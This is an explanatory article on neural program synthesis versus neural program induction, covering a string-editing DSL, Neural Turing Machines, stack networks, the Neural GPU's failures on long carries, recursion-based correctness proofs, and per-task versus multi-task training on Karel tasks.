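# Neural program synthesis and neural program induction: which yields programs that people can read

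## Learning a program from examples: two kinds of result

Program synthesis and program induction are two ways for a computer to learn a procedure from examples of what it should do. In program synthesis, the learner writes a program as text that a person can read and a machine can run. In program induction, the learner produces answers for new inputs without writing a program. The procedure stays inside a neural network, in its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) or its activations (the values the network computes as it runs). Many neural networks of both kinds appeared from 2014 onwards, mostly for small tasks such as copying a list or tidying a spreadsheet column.

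The spreadsheet column makes the difference easy to see. Parisotto, Mohamed and colleagues (2016), in *Neuro-Symbolic Program Synthesis*, start from a list of full names that a user wants to cut down to a surname and an initial:

| Input | Output |
|---|---|
| William Henry Charles | Charles, W. |
| Michael Johnson | Johnson, M. |
| Barack Rogers | Rogers, B. |
| Martha D. Saunders | Saunders, M. |
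| Peter T Gates | Gates, P. |

The user supplies these rows and expects the computer to deal with the rest of the column. In the small language that Parisotto and colleagues use, the following program does the job:

```
Concat(f1, ConstStr(", "), f2, ConstStr("."))

f1 = SubStr(v, (" ", -1, End), ConstPos(-1))
f2 = SubStr(v, ConstPos(0), ConstPos(1))
```

Here v is the input string, and Concat joins four pieces in order. ConstStr supplies the two fixed pieces, ", " and ".". SubStr extracts the other two, f1 and f2, from v by taking the text between two positions. f1 runs from the end of the last space (the −1 means counting from the right) to the end of the string, so it is "Charles". f2 runs from position 0 to position 1, so it is the first letter, "W". The result is "Charles, W."

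A reader who has followed this far can also predict what the program will do with names that are not in the list. "Vincent van Gogh" will become "Gogh, V.", which the user may not want. "Plato" contains no space, so f1 has no starting position and the program gives no answer. These predictions depend on having the language's rules right. Parisotto and colleagues describe position −1 in words as the end of the string, but the formal rule in their appendix, taken literally, stops one character earlier and gives "Charle".

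Given the same five rows and a new name, such as "Ada Byron King", an induction model returns only the string "King, A." if it works correctly. *RobustFill* (Devlin, Uesato and colleagues, 2017) presents a model of this type for spreadsheet tasks. It reads the example pairs together with the new input and produces the output one character at a time, without an explicit program. *RobustFill* describes the model as inducing a *latent* program, a procedure that the network follows but never writes down. A user can find out what the model does with "Vincent van Gogh" only by running it on that name, and the result doesn't show how it will handle the next one.

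### Programs, specifications and languages

A program here is a finite text in a language whose fixed rules determine what the text does on any input. Gulwani, Polozov and Singh, in *Program Synthesis*, define synthesis as the automatic search for a program that meets a user's intent, as expressed in a specification. A specification can be a logical formula or a sentence of English. Devlin and colleagues point out that writing a formula is often harder than writing the program. Most of the neural work therefore relies on input-output examples, which pair an input with its correct output but give the learner rather little information. Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Introduction to Program Synthesis*, distinguishes programming by example, where the user gives only inputs and outputs, from programming by demonstration, where the user also shows how the output was produced.

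Write the examples as (i₁, o₁), …, (iₙ, oₙ). A program P is *consistent* with them if P(iⱼ) = oⱼ for every j from 1 to n. That is a weaker demand than it looks. Suppose f1 in the name program picked out the last unbroken run of letters, which the language also allows:

```
f1 = SubStr(v, (Alphabets, -1, Start), (Alphabets, -1, End))
```

The altered program gives the same output as the original on all five rows. But on "Mary Smith-Jones" the original gives "Smith-Jones, M." and the altered one gives "Jones, M.", and the five examples don't favour either. Devlin and colleagues therefore treat consistency with the examples as necessary but not sufficient for a correct program. A synthesizer can at least check consistency by running each candidate program on the examples, whereas an induction model produces no candidate program to run.

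The name program is written in a domain-specific language (DSL), a small programming language for one kind of task, here editing strings. The language has no loops or conditionals. A program is a chain of pieces, each either a constant or a substring. The start and end of a substring are each given by a number or by the edge of a pattern, such as a run of digits or capitals. The language closely follows the one behind Flash Fill, the Microsoft Excel 2013 feature that completes a column from a few examples. Gulwani, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues explain in *Inductive Programming Meets the Real World* that designing a DSL requires a compromise, because the language must be expressive enough to capture real tasks in its domain yet restricted enough for a computer to learn programs in it efficiently.

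Kant (2018), in *Recent Advances in Neural Program Synthesis*, distinguishes program synthesis from program induction by imagining two black boxes that take examples and then produce outputs for new inputs. The synthesis box lets the user see how the program it has produced works, while the induction box only mimics the program and keeps its operations hidden. In Kant's illustration, Alice shows Bob the pairs (3, 9), (5, 25) and (9, 81), then asks about 10, and Bob answers 100. Alice can test larger or stranger numbers, but she can't be sure that Bob has the right rule rather than a close approximation unless he tells her that the rule is x².

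Alice's position suggests a working definition of "interpretable", a common word in this literature. A result is interpretable if a person can read it and say what it will do on a new input. The name program meets this definition, at least for a reader who has learned the few operations in its language. The string "King, A." is the result for Ada Byron King only, so a reader can't use it to work out the result for another name.

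### Conflicting uses of "program induction"

Kant's definitions are common among people who work with neural networks, but they are far from universal. In logic, induction ordinarily means reasoning from instances to a general rule. An older field, inductive programming, takes its name from this sense and learns explicit programs from small numbers of examples. Gulwani and colleagues, in their article on the field, list comprehensible results among the features that set it apart from most machine learning. "Induction" has therefore long been used for producing the kind of readable program that induction in Kant's sense does not provide.

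*Type-driven Neural Programming by Example* (2020), a master's thesis from the University of Amsterdam, traces the confusion to an older usage, in which synthesis meant deducing a program from a complete specification of the desired behaviour and induction meant generating one from a partial specification, such as a few examples. By that definition, the name program was produced by program induction. Later authors widened "synthesis" to include generating programs from examples, so "induction" could then be used for networks that return no program.

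The neural literature uses "program induction" in both senses. TerpreT is a language for stating program-learning problems so that several different solvers can work on them. Gaunt, Kushman and colleagues (2016) put "program induction" in the subtitle of *TERPRET*, but they say at the outset that they want to synthesize source code, and their system outputs source code. Hernest (2019), in *Experiments with a PCCoder extension*, first uses "program induction" for networks that yield no interpretable model, and shortly afterwards for the aim of DeepCoder, a system whose output is a program.

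By 2024 one line of work had reversed the vocabulary. In *Combining Induction and Transduction for Abstract Reasoning*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2024) train networks on ARC, a collection of puzzles about coloured grids. They use "induction" for writing an explicit Python function that explains the examples, and "transduction" for predicting the output directly. *ARC Prize 2024* (2024), the technical report of a competition on the same puzzles, likewise treats "program synthesis" and "induction" as synonyms. *Searching Latent Program Spaces* (2024), released in the same month as Li and colleagues' paper, instead uses "program induction" for a method that searches among latent programs, which are points in a continuous space that no one can read as code.

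A reader who misses the switch in terms can get a result backwards. Devlin and colleagues report that their synthesis model outperformed their induction model, but Li and colleagues cite the same paper as finding induction superior. Both statements are correct because the two papers use the terms differently. Kant's usage is more useful for discussing readability, since synthesis there means producing a written procedure, while induction means leaving the procedure in the network.

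### Readability and the number of tasks

Whether people can read the result is a separate question from how many tasks a trained model can serve, though the two are easy to confuse. In per-task training, researchers fit a separate set of parameters for every new task by gradient descent, which reduces the model's error through many small adjustments. A network that has learned to copy lists must be trained again from the start to reverse them. A multi-task model is trained once, on many tasks, and then handles a new task from its examples without retraining. Rishabh Singh, who co-authored the TerpreT paper and both papers on string editing, links the two questions on a slide in *Neural (Meta) Program Synthesis*, where he labels neural program induction as both single-task learning and non-interpretable. That pairing fits the best-known induction networks of 2014 to 2016, but it does not follow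 from the definition of induction, and the model that Devlin and colleagues built is a counterexample.

| | Per-task training | Multi-task model |
|---|---|---|
| **Hidden result** | Neural Turing Machine; Neural Random-Access Machines (disputed) | Induction model of Devlin and colleagues |
| **Readable result** | TerpreT, when trained by gradient descent; Neural Random-Access Machines (disputed) | String synthesizer of Parisotto and colleagues |

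The Neural Turing Machine, which Graves, Wayne and Danihelka introduced in 2014, is a network with an external memory. It learns tasks such as copying and sorting, one at a time, but doesn't produce a program that people can read. TerpreT also learns one task at a time, but it fits the text of a program to the examples. The two systems in the right-hand column both learned from large numbers of artificial string-editing tasks, and either can attempt the name task from the five rows without further training. One writes a program for the task, while the other produces only the output, "King, A."

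Neural Random-Access Machines appear twice because researchers disagree about where they belong. In this design, a trained network called the controller decides at each step how to wire together fixed operations such as addition or reading from memory. In *Neural Random-Access Machines*, Kurach, Andrychowicz and Sutskever (2015) examined the wiring by hand for two tasks, copying a list and adding one to each of its elements. They verified that both solutions work on lists of any length if the machine can run for enough steps. This is a fair example of people reading a procedure and predicting what it will do. They could do this because they had replaced each soft choice in the trained model with its most probable option, a step called discretization. But on four of their ten tasks, the discretized models performed very poorly.

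Parisotto and colleagues count the design among the methods that learn interpretable programs. Gaunt and colleagues group it with the models that output no program, because the procedure is hidden in the controller and an observer can understand it only through its runs on specific inputs. Devlin and colleagues agree with Gaunt and list the design under induction, with TerpreT under synthesis. The disagreement is partly about whether to look at the controller, which is an ordinary opaque network, or at the wiring it learns, which can be simple enough to draw for an easy task.

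### The 2016 argument for networks that write programs

Parisotto and colleagues had both questions in mind, and they give interpretability and scaling to many tasks as their two motives. Their argument has four premises:

1. Induction models take a great deal of computation and are hard to train.
2. Each task needs a model of its own.
3. The learned mapping is hard to interpret or to verify, because a neural network defines it.
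4. The gradient-trained models that do yield readable programs still need a separate model for each task.

They conclude that researchers should train a network once, on many tasks, to write programs in a DSL. A new task would then need only a few examples, and the user would get a program that people can inspect.

For premise 4, the paper cites four systems: Neural Random-Access Machines, TerpreT, Differentiable Forth (which fills gaps in a program that the user has partly written) and Adaptive Neural Compilation (which starts from a user's program and optimises it). The argument needs this premise because someone who accepted only the other three could reply that readable results were already available in 2016 to anyone willing to train a model per task. The paper answers that many users want programs in real time and for a large number of tasks; a person who has typed five names into a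 spreadsheet, for example, will not wait while a network trains.

The opposite solution is to keep the procedure hidden and train one model for many tasks. Premises 1, 2 and 4 are weak objections to this. Demanding training matters less if it happens only once, and such a model doesn't have to start afresh for each task. Only premise 3 is a serious objection. Devlin and colleagues built an induction model of this kind a year later.

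The four premises also don't explain why a neural network should write the program when Flash Fill already produced programs from examples without one. Parisotto and colleagues separately object that designers of hand-built synthesizers must put much engineering and research into heuristics that keep the search for a program manageable, and that even then the systems can find only programs of limited sizes and types. They proposed having a network learn to guide the search from data. A computer can generate this data by drawing programs at random from the DSL, making up suitable inputs and running the programs on them to get the outputs. The network then trains on these examples, learning to write the program behind each set.

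## Programs hidden in network weights: Neural Turing Machines, stack networks and the Neural GPU

Parisotto and colleagues argued that a procedure held in a neural network is hard to interpret or to verify. These are separate claims, since people might be able to prove that a network's procedure works without being able to read it. Three induction designs from 2014 and 2015 can help test both claims, because they learn tasks such as copying a list or adding two numbers, where the right answer is known for every input. All three learn from examples by gradient descent. They replace the discrete steps of an ordinary program with continuous ones, so that a small change in a weight makes a small change in the output.

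### Attention over a memory

Graves, Wayne and Danihelka (2014), in *Neural Turing Machines*, connected a controller to an external memory. The memory is a table of N rows, or locations, and each row M(i) is a list of numbers. At every step the controller takes in the next piece of input together with what it read from memory the step before. It produces an output and a set of signals that steer one or more read and write heads. A head doesn't point at a single location. It has a weight w(i) for every location, none below zero and all adding up to 1, so its position is a soft value. The controller's signals set these weights in four stages:

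```
match     wᶜ(i) = exp(β · K[k, M(i)]) / Σⱼ exp(β · K[k, M(j)])
blend     wᵍ(i) = g · wᶜ(i) + (1 − g) · w_old(i)
shift     wˢ(i) = Σⱼ wᵍ(j) · s(i − j)
sharpen   w(i)  = wˢ(i)^γ / Σⱼ wˢ(j)^γ
```

In the first line, k is a search key that the controller emits, K measures how similar the key is to each row, and β sets how strongly the weights concentrate on the best match. The second line mixes the result with the head's weights from the previous step, in a proportion g between 0 and 1. When g = 0, the key has no effect and the previous weights are used unchanged. The third line shifts the weights along the table, with a share s(1) moving one place, s(2) moving two, and so on. Weights that move past the end of the table return to the start. The last line increases the differences between the weights, using an exponent γ of at least 1.

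Without the sharpening in the last line, the head's weight would soon spread over several locations. Suppose that all its weight is on location 5 and the controller assigns 0.1 to staying put, 0.8 to moving one place and 0.1 to moving two. After this move, location 6 has a weight of 0.8. After a second identical move, location 7 has only 0.66, and the rest is spread over four other locations. Sharpening with γ = 2 after the first move would have raised the 0.8 to 0.97.

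Once the weights are set, a read head returns a weighted average r of all the rows. A write head partly erases each row and then adds something to it:

```
read      r     = Σᵢ w(i) · M(i)
erase     M′(i) = M(i) · (1 − w(i) · e)
add       M(i)  = M′(i) + w(i) · a
```

Here e and a are lists of numbers from the controller, and the multiplication is entry by entry. A head with all its weight on one row reads or writes much as an ordinary computer reads or overwrites one memory cell.

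The procedure resides in the trained weights. With the simpler of two controllers, there were 17,162 of these for copying and 508,305 for sorting. A reader can learn very little from such a list, but the heads' attention is open to view. Graves and colleagues trained a network to copy sequences of up to 20 random vectors, then plotted where its heads read and wrote on a test sequence. The write head moved along the memory one location at a time. When the input ended, the read head went back to the start and passed over the same locations in the same order. From these plots they inferred a procedure, which comes to this:

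```
go to the start location
until the end marker arrives: store the input, move on one place
go back to the start location
keep going: fetch a vector, output it, move on one place
```

This looks like a program, and a person could use it to predict what the network will do with any sequence that fits in memory. That prediction fails at length 120. The sequence fit in the memory's 128 locations, but the network output one vector twice and pushed every later vector back by one place. The four lines above would not produce that error. Graves and colleagues presented the pseudocode only as what they believed the network was doing.

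The attention plot is a trace, a record of what the controller did on one input, while a program also determines what happens on untried inputs. To get a program from a trace, a person has to guess a rule that fits it, and the network may not follow that rule on other inputs. In the sorting task, for example, Graves and colleagues suspected that each item's priority determined where the network stored it, so they fitted a linear function of the priority to the observed write locations. The close fit supports their hypothesis but doesn't prove that the network computes that function.

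### Soft push and pop

Joulin and Mikolov (2015), in *Inferring Algorithmic Patterns with Stack-Augmented Recurrent Nets*, used a simpler memory. A stack is a pile in which a program can push a new value onto the top or pop the top value off. Their network reads a stream of symbols and predicts the next one. For each symbol x it computes:

```
hidden state   h    = σ(U·x + R·h_old + P·s_old)
action         a    = softmax(A·h)
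top of stack   s[0] = a[push]·σ(D·h) + a[pop]·s_old[1]
below the top  s[i] = a[push]·s_old[i−1] + a[pop]·s_old[i+1]
prediction     y    = softmax(V·h)
```

The capital letters are tables of trained weights, which store the procedure. The function σ maps any number to the range 0 to 1, while softmax turns a list of numbers into proportions that add up to 1. The hidden state h depends on the current symbol, the previous hidden state and the top few entries of the stack. The network then blends pushing and popping in the proportions a[push] and a[pop]. If a[push] is 0.9 and a[pop] is 0.1, the new top is 0.9 times the new value plus 0.1 times the value that was second from the top. For the counting tasks, Joulin and Mikolov set R to zero so that the network could remember earlier symbols only through its stacks.

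One of these tasks is to predict sequences in which a run of a's comes before a run of b's twice as long. The network can't know how many a's are coming, but once the b's begin it should know exactly when they will end. Joulin and Mikolov printed every action of a network with two stacks on a sequence of six a's and twelve b's:

| Symbol read | Stack 1 | Stack 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1st a | push | pop |
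| 2nd to 6th a | push | push |
| 1st b | push | push |
| 2nd to 7th b | pop | push |
| 8th to 12th b | pop | pop |

On the second b, the network pushes a special value, 0.56, onto the second stack, then pushes values close to zero on top of it. When the first stack is empty, the network starts popping the second. The 0.56 returns to the top on the twelfth b, and the network then gives a probability of 0.99 that the next symbol is an a.

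This trace is much easier to follow than an attention plot, and Joulin and Mikolov summarize it in a rule. The first stack pushes on a and pops on b, while on b the second stack pushes if the first isn't empty and pops otherwise. The rule is nearly right, but in the trace the first stack also pushes on the first b, which affects the count. Someone who followed the rule exactly, and pushed the marker on the first b, would get it back before the twelfth b and predict the a too early.

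The network for binary addition had ten stacks and is harder to interpret. Joulin and Mikolov labelled the stacks of one successful network with their own interpretation, in which one stack tracks which part of the sum the network is reading or writing, another holds the carry, and the first number goes onto two stacks before being copied to a third. They trained on sums whose two numbers had fewer than 20 digits in total and tested on sums with up to 60. Only some runs generalized to the longer sums.

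On sequences of a's, b's and c's in which the number of c's equals the number of a's and b's combined, the stack network with soft actions handled 43.3% of the lengths tested. Rounding its actions to plain pushes and pops raised this to 100%. Rounding also makes the trace clearer, but it doesn't produce a program, because the hidden state still determines whether to push or pop and what value to push.

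### The Neural GPU

Both of these designs work through a long chain of small steps, which makes them slow and hard to train. (Researchers are still working on this; *Parallelizable Neural Turing Machines*, a paper from 2026, describes a variant of the older design.) Kaiser and Sutskever (2015), in *Neural GPUs Learn Algorithms*, instead updated the whole memory at once, much as a graphics processor does many small operations in parallel. Their memory s is a grid, four cells wide and as long as the input, with 24 numbers in every cell. The input symbols go into the first column and everything else starts at zero. A single update of the grid is:

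```
u     = σ(U′ * s + B′)
r     = σ(U″ * s + B″)
s_new = u ⊙ s + (1 − u) ⊙ tanh(U * (r ⊙ s) + B)
```

The star stands for convolution, which computes a new value for each cell from the three-by-three block around it, using the same weights everywhere on the grid. ⊙ is entry-by-entry multiplication, and tanh maps numbers into the range from −1 to 1. A cell keeps its old contents where u is close to 1 and takes the new value where u is close to 0. The numbers in r set how much of the old contents goes into computing that new value. Two such updates, each with its own weights, make up one step. For an input of n symbols, the network repeats the step n times, then picks the most probable symbol at each position in the first column.

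Two 20-bit numbers with a plus sign between them make 41 symbols, so the network takes 41 steps. For two 2,000-bit numbers it takes 4,001 steps, using the same set of about 30,000 weights. In one update a cell can affect only cells up to two places away, so information that has to travel far, such as a carry, needs many updates.

Kaiser and Sutskever trained on numbers of up to 20 bits and counted an answer as correct only if every bit was right. For comparison they trained the stack network and an LSTM, a standard recurrent network, with attention over its input. These are the percentages of correct binary sums:

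| Length of each number | Neural GPU | Stack network | LSTM with attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 bits | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 25 bits | 100 | 100 | 73 |
| 100 bits | 100 | 88 | 0 |
| 200 bits | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 2,000 bits | 100 | 0 | 0 |

The Neural GPU also scored 100% on binary multiplication at every length up to 2,000 bits, while the LSTM couldn't learn even the training examples. Kaiser and Sutskever stopped near 2,000 bits only because of technical limits. The result was striking for 2015 because multiplication takes many more operations than there are digits, and no earlier network had learned such a task in a way that worked on inputs much longer than its training examples.

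Each figure is the best of 729 training runs. Usually only a few of the Neural GPUs worked without error at 2,000 bits, although many more worked at 40 or 200. With the full set of training techniques, nearly all the multiplication models fitted their training data, so only tests on longer numbers could show which ones were good.

The Neural GPU's procedure is stored in its convolution weights. Without extracting code from the network, a person can only watch its grid change, which Kaiser and Sutskever recorded in a video. The video shows fairly clearly that, to output a sequence twice, the network moves part of the pattern down the grid at each step. They don't similarly explain how the network multiplies.

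### Failures on long carries

A perfect score on a sample says nothing about the kinds of input that the sample leaves out. Price, Zaremba and Sutskever (2016), in *Extensions and Limitations of the Neural GPU*, trained new Neural GPUs and went looking for such inputs. On random numbers much longer than the training examples, their good models got over 99% of sums entirely right. The same models failed far more often on sums like this one:

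```
  0 1 1 1 1 1
+ 0 0 0 0 0 1
= 1 0 0 0 0 0
```

The rightmost column produces a carry, and the next four columns pass it on. A column passes a carry on when exactly one of its two bits is 1, which happens half the time in random numbers. The chance that a carry travels k steps is therefore 2⁻ᵏ, or about one in a million for twenty steps. A random 2,000-bit sum has 2,000 places for a carry to begin, but fewer than one in 500 such sums contains a carry that long. A model could fail on every such carry and still score over 99% on random sums. Price and colleagues found that their binary models typically failed once a carry had to travel more than 20 steps.

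In decimal addition, a column passes a carry on when its digits add up to nine, which happens one time in ten, so the chance that a carry travels k steps is 10⁻ᵏ. Most of the decimal models became unreliable when a carry travelled more than six steps. Price and colleagues tried to fix this by adding long carries to the training data. Their training numbers had 20 digits, so a carry could travel at most 20 steps. The resulting models usually handled carries of 20 steps but not 30. They seem to have learned to carry over a limited distance instead of learning the general rule, which works over any distance.

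Price and colleagues trained one decimal-addition model 1,121 times with different random seeds to see how much depends on luck. For each run, they measured the carry length at which the model began to get more than half its answers wrong. This was between 7 and 9 digits for 94% of the models. Nearly all the others, 5.5% of the total, worked up to at least 33 digits, and 1% reached 52. The best model reached 112. They estimated that if the pattern among the better models continued, finding one that could carry across 1,000 digits would take about 200 million attempts.

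One multiplication model was nearly perfect on random decimal numbers of up to 100 digits and gave the right answer for 2 × 2, but it got 2 × 2 wrong when each 2 had a long row of zeros in front of it. Another model, picked at random, failed on 38 of the 100 possible pairs of single digits when they were padded in this way. Different models failed on different padded pairs, so averaging several models removes this problem, but it doesn't help with long carries, where all the models failed.

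Price and colleagues didn't test the models behind the original scores at 2,000 bits. Those models may have been among the rare good ones, but a score on random numbers can't show whether they were. A person who reads a written program for column addition can see that it treats every column alike, so the length of a carry makes no difference. People could find the Neural GPU's fault only because they understood addition well enough to know where to look. On an unfamiliar task they wouldn't have known which one-in-a-million inputs to try, so the complaint about verification holds for this design.

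### Proof by recursion

The best reply to that complaint came from a design with more structure. Reed and de Freitas (2015), in *Neural Programmer-Interpreters*, built a network that works by calling subprograms. To add two numbers it has a scratch pad with a row for each number, a row for carries and a row for the answer, and a pointer into each row. One step goes as follows:

```
s = f_enc(e, a)              what the pointers show, with the arguments
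h = f_lstm(s, p, h_old)      new hidden state
r = f_end(h)                 probability that the current program ends
k = f_prog(h)                key for the next program
a_next = f_arg(h)            arguments for the next program
```

Here e is the part of the scratch pad under the pointers, and p is the current program, stored as a list of numbers in a table. The network calls the program in the table whose key best matches k. To add 96 and 125, the program ADD calls ADD1, which writes a 1 in the answer row and calls CARRY. ADD then calls LSHIFT, which moves the pointers one column left, and so on.

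Anyone can follow a trace like this, mainly because people chose and named the subprograms. Reed and de Freitas trained their network on execution traces rather than input-output examples. These traces record which program calls which, and with what arguments, while a correct algorithm runs. The network learns to reproduce the calls, but the rule for choosing the next one is still hidden in the weights and can go wrong. The network added numbers of up to 3,000 digits without error, but when it was trained to sort lists of up to 20 items, it broke down at around 60 because its pointers swept across the list for the wrong number of steps.

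Cai, Shin and Song (2017), in *Making Neural Programming Architectures Generalize via Recursion*, traced this kind of failure to the hidden state h. In the original traces, ADD stays active for the whole sum and loops over the columns, so h accumulates something from every column and could come to depend on how many have been processed. They rewrote the traces so that ADD processes one column, moves left and then calls itself. The design resets h to zero at every call, so anything ADD needs from earlier columns, such as a carry, is on the scratch pad. Kant points out that a Neural Random-Access Machine can't do this, because its operations are fixed in advance rather than learned, so it has nothing to call recursively.

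This small change makes a proof possible. Each call to ADD runs for a fixed number of steps and involves only two neighbouring columns, so there are finitely many situations that it can ever meet. Let V be the set of all step-input sequences that can arise within one call. Write M(i) for what the network does next on a sequence i, and P(i) for what the correct program does. The claim to check is:

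```
M(i) = P(i)   for every i in V
```

If this holds, the first call leaves the scratch pad exactly as the correct program would. The second call then starts from a situation that V also covers, and the same reasoning applies to every later column. Cai and colleagues found that 20,181 addition problems are enough to produce everything in V. They trained a network on 200 traces of sums with at most three digits, and it passed all 20,181, so it adds numbers of any length, no matter how many columns a carry passes through.

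The proof assumes that both numbers have the same length and no leading zeros. This matters because zero-padding caused errors in the Neural GPU, but Cai and colleagues note that a somewhat larger set of problems would remove the assumption. They also trained a version without recursion, which made no errors on sums of up to 5,000 digits, so nobody could have distinguished it from the recursive version by test results alone.

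After training on bubble sort with lists of two items, the network without recursion sorted 6.7% of lists of three and none of the lists of eight, while the recursive network sorted every list tested, up to 90 items. For quicksort, four training traces were enough, and a single list of ten numbers covered all of V. V could be this small because the network received only the results of comparisons, such as whether one number was larger than another, not the numbers themselves.

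The weights of these networks are no easier to read than before, but people can verify the hidden procedure and so be certain of what the network will do. To do this, someone must already have a correct program P, because P supplies the training traces, in recursive form, and the proof consists of comparing the network with P. Cai and colleagues had to work out V carefully for each task, and small changes in how they set up a task made this much harder. The method also fails when there are too many possible observations to list, as with photographs of handwritten digits. Its main limitation is that it cannot help with a network that has found its own procedure from examples, which is what the Neural GPU was for.

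### Arithmetic at any length in 2025 and 2026

Ten years after the Neural GPU, researchers have trained networks that pass far harder tests, and have proved a few of these networks correct. Most transformers (the type of network behind current language models) did less well when trained specifically for arithmetic. Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2025) review that work in *Exact Learning of Arithmetic with Differentiable Agents* and find that, when the data was formatted helpfully, transformers could handle problems two to three times as long as those in training, with high but imperfect accuracy.

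Their own network did much better. It moves around a grid one cell at a time, and at each step it reads a symbol, writes one and chooses a direction. It learned from recordings of a hand-written program that works the same way. The recordings contained the program's symbols and movements but not its internal states. With just 20 recordings of binary sums, of at most three digits each, the network correctly added 3,850-digit numbers before the hardware ran out of memory. It reached 2,450 digits in decimal addition, 600 in binary multiplication and 180 in decimal multiplication. Papazov and colleagues did help the network by giving it exactly as many hidden dimensions as the hand-written program had states.

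Papazov and colleagues had read about the Neural GPU's failures and added a tougher test using numbers that repeat a single digit, which they had found hardest. On this test, they report that the Neural GPU handles binary addition of at most 20 digits, while their own network reaches 3,850. But adding such numbers never requires one carry to travel far. In 777 + 555 every column produces its own carry, and in 444 + 555 none does. A network that works cell by cell may well handle long carries, but these sums don't test that. Papazov and colleagues say they rely on tests and have no proof, and they note that no general method can decide whether two machines of this kind always behave alike.

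They also cite a theorem by Gold as a reason for training on recordings. Gold proved that no algorithm can learn every computable function exactly from input-output examples alone, however many it receives. This doesn't rule out learning a single function such as addition, but it means that no learner is guaranteed to succeed on every task from such examples.

Another approach is to build a network whose weights people can check. In *Universal Transformers for Circuit Computations*, Ito, Puri and colleagues (2026) set the 280 weights of a tiny transformer by hand so that it evaluates logical expressions such as ((1 or 0) and (not 0)). On each pass, it counts brackets to find the innermost parts and replaces each with its value. They prove that an expression nested d levels deep takes d passes, for any d. When they instead trained the network from random weights on expressions one or two levels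 deep, the weights became interpretable and the network worked on deeper expressions. It also scored 100% on modular arithmetic (arithmetic that wraps round, like hours on a clock) and on nested list operations, but the tasks did not include adding long numbers.

*Sketchpad* (Mohsenvand, October 2026) proves that a trained model can do long arithmetic exactly. The model is a small language model that can also read images, trained to do schoolbook arithmetic on a drawn sheet. At each step it receives only an image of three cells and the name of the current operation. It returns a digit, a carry or borrow, and the next operation. Ordinary code writes these on the sheet and moves to the next three cells. Only 2,446 different inputs can occur. Mohsenvand used the proof checker Lean to prove that the model is exact at every length if and only if it is right on all of them. The model passes this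 check, which takes three and a half minutes on a laptop.

The reasoning is the same as Cai and colleagues', but with no hidden state. Mohsenvand also proves a result in the other direction. If each step can also read the earlier steps, as when a language model writes out its working, then for any finite set of tests, some model passes them all but fails on a longer problem. A model of this kind may be exact, but testing alone cannot prove that it is.

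Mohsenvand also gave ten other language models 220 problems, with sums of up to 1,000 digits and products of numbers of up to 20 digits. GPT-6.1 Sol solved 217, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 216 and Gemini 4 Argon solved 207. These three got every product right, and all their errors were on sums of 300 or 1,000 digits. GPT-6.1 Sol's three wrong answers looked just like its right ones. The small model on its sheet solved all 220. Mohsenvand had trained it directly on the 2,446 views and their correct answers, so it didn't discover how to add. Conventional code lays out the sums and moves the view, and the Lean proof assumes that this code is correct.

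## Why these models are trained anew for each task

Kaiser and Sutskever trained some Neural GPUs to copy a sequence of bits and others, with exactly the same design, to reverse one. Given 1 0 0, a copying network returns 1 0 0 and a reversing network returns 0 0 1. The input is the same in both cases, so only the weights can determine which output appears. Let f be the network and θ its weights. Training on one task searches for:

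```
θ* = the θ that minimizes  Σⱼ loss( f_θ(iⱼ), oⱼ )
```

The pairs (iⱼ, oⱼ) are examples of that task, and the loss measures how far the network's answer is from the correct one. Everything the network learns about the task is stored in θ*, so a new task needs a new θ*. This is true even with an external memory, because a Neural Turing Machine starts every sequence with a fresh memory and can carry what it learns from one training example to the next only in its weights.

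Finding a new θ* means repeating most of the work. Researchers need new examples and may need a curriculum, a schedule that goes from easy examples to hard ones. Kaiser and Sutskever, for instance, mostly withheld seven-digit numbers from a network until it did well enough on six-digit ones. Researchers also have to choose hyperparameters, the settings fixed before training, such as the size of each adjustment to the weights. Each Neural GPU result came from 729 runs, which covered every combination of three values for each of six settings. The shape of the network may have to change too. The simpler Neural Turing Machine needed one head for copying but eight for sorting.

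### A spreadsheet user with five examples

A user who has typed five names into a spreadsheet can't do any of this. Five examples are also far too few to determine thousands of weights, because countless settings would reproduce all five outputs and most of them would fail on the sixth name. Devlin, Bunel and colleagues (2017) write in *Neural Program Meta-Induction*, a separate paper from *RobustFill*, that training a deep network from scratch on a handful of examples is typically infeasible. With fewer than about 100, they expect significant overfitting, where a network fits its examples without learning the rule. Microsoft's *New Meta-learning Techniques for Neural Program Induction*, a short account of the same research, gives the usual requirement as hundreds of thousands to millions of examples.

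The user can't reasonably supply more examples, because typing the outputs for all 1,000 names in a column would mean doing the whole job by hand. Researchers who train a network to sort can generate as many examples as they like with an ordinary sorting program. But then a program for the task already exists, so the trained network is mainly of scientific interest.

### Examples, computation and transfer

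Per-task training can have three drawbacks. It may need many examples of the new task, it may need a lot of computation to fit them, and it may lack transfer, meaning that learning earlier tasks does not make the new one easier to learn. A method can have one of these drawbacks without the others, although people often treat them as the same.

TerpreT shows that a method can need few examples but a lot of computation. Gaunt and colleagues specified each task with only 5 to 16 examples, yet they made up to 2,400 training attempts on a single task, and even the fastest runs took over a minute. Few examples can be enough because TerpreT searches among short programs in a restricted language, which leaves far fewer possibilities than thousands of freely adjustable weights. Singh's slide comparing the approaches lists readable per-task synthesis under "lots of examples", which doesn't fit TerpreT.

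Bunel, Hausknecht and colleagues (2018), in *Leveraging Grammar and Reinforcement Learning for Neural Program Synthesis*, describe the drawback more accurately as having to learn from scratch for each new program. Models trained for a single task therefore need heavy computation each time and transfer nothing to the next task, whether their programs are readable or hidden, but those with readable programs don't necessarily need as many examples.

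### One hidden model for many tasks

A hidden procedure can work for more than one task. An early sign of this came from a 2014 test of the Neural Turing Machine, in which each sequence of bits followed its own random table of probabilities. A single trained network adapted to each new table as it read the sequence, apparently by keeping counts in its memory, and its predictions were nearly optimal.

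*Neural Program Meta-Induction* tested the idea on much harder tasks. Its tasks come from Karel, a teaching language from the 1980s in which a program steers a robot around a grid. The language has loops and conditionals but no variables. Bunel and colleagues give this example:

```
def run():
    repeat(4):
        putMarker()
        move()
        turnLeft()
```

Devlin and colleagues generated Karel programs at random, with up to 20 statements and up to four levels of nested loops and conditionals. They ran each program on random grids of 2 to 20 cells a side, and the grids before and after a run formed one input-output example. The networks never saw the programs. Given a new grid, a network had to predict the changes that the program would make. If the program made the robot walk round a square of four cells, leave a marker in each and return to its starting position, the network had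 to predict four added markers and no change to the robot's position. An answer counted as correct only if the whole resulting grid was right.

The plain model learns one task from scratch. The portfolio-adapted model also learns one task at a time, but it starts from a network already trained on another Karel task, which allows some transfer. If several such networks are available, training starts from the one that best predicts the new task's examples.

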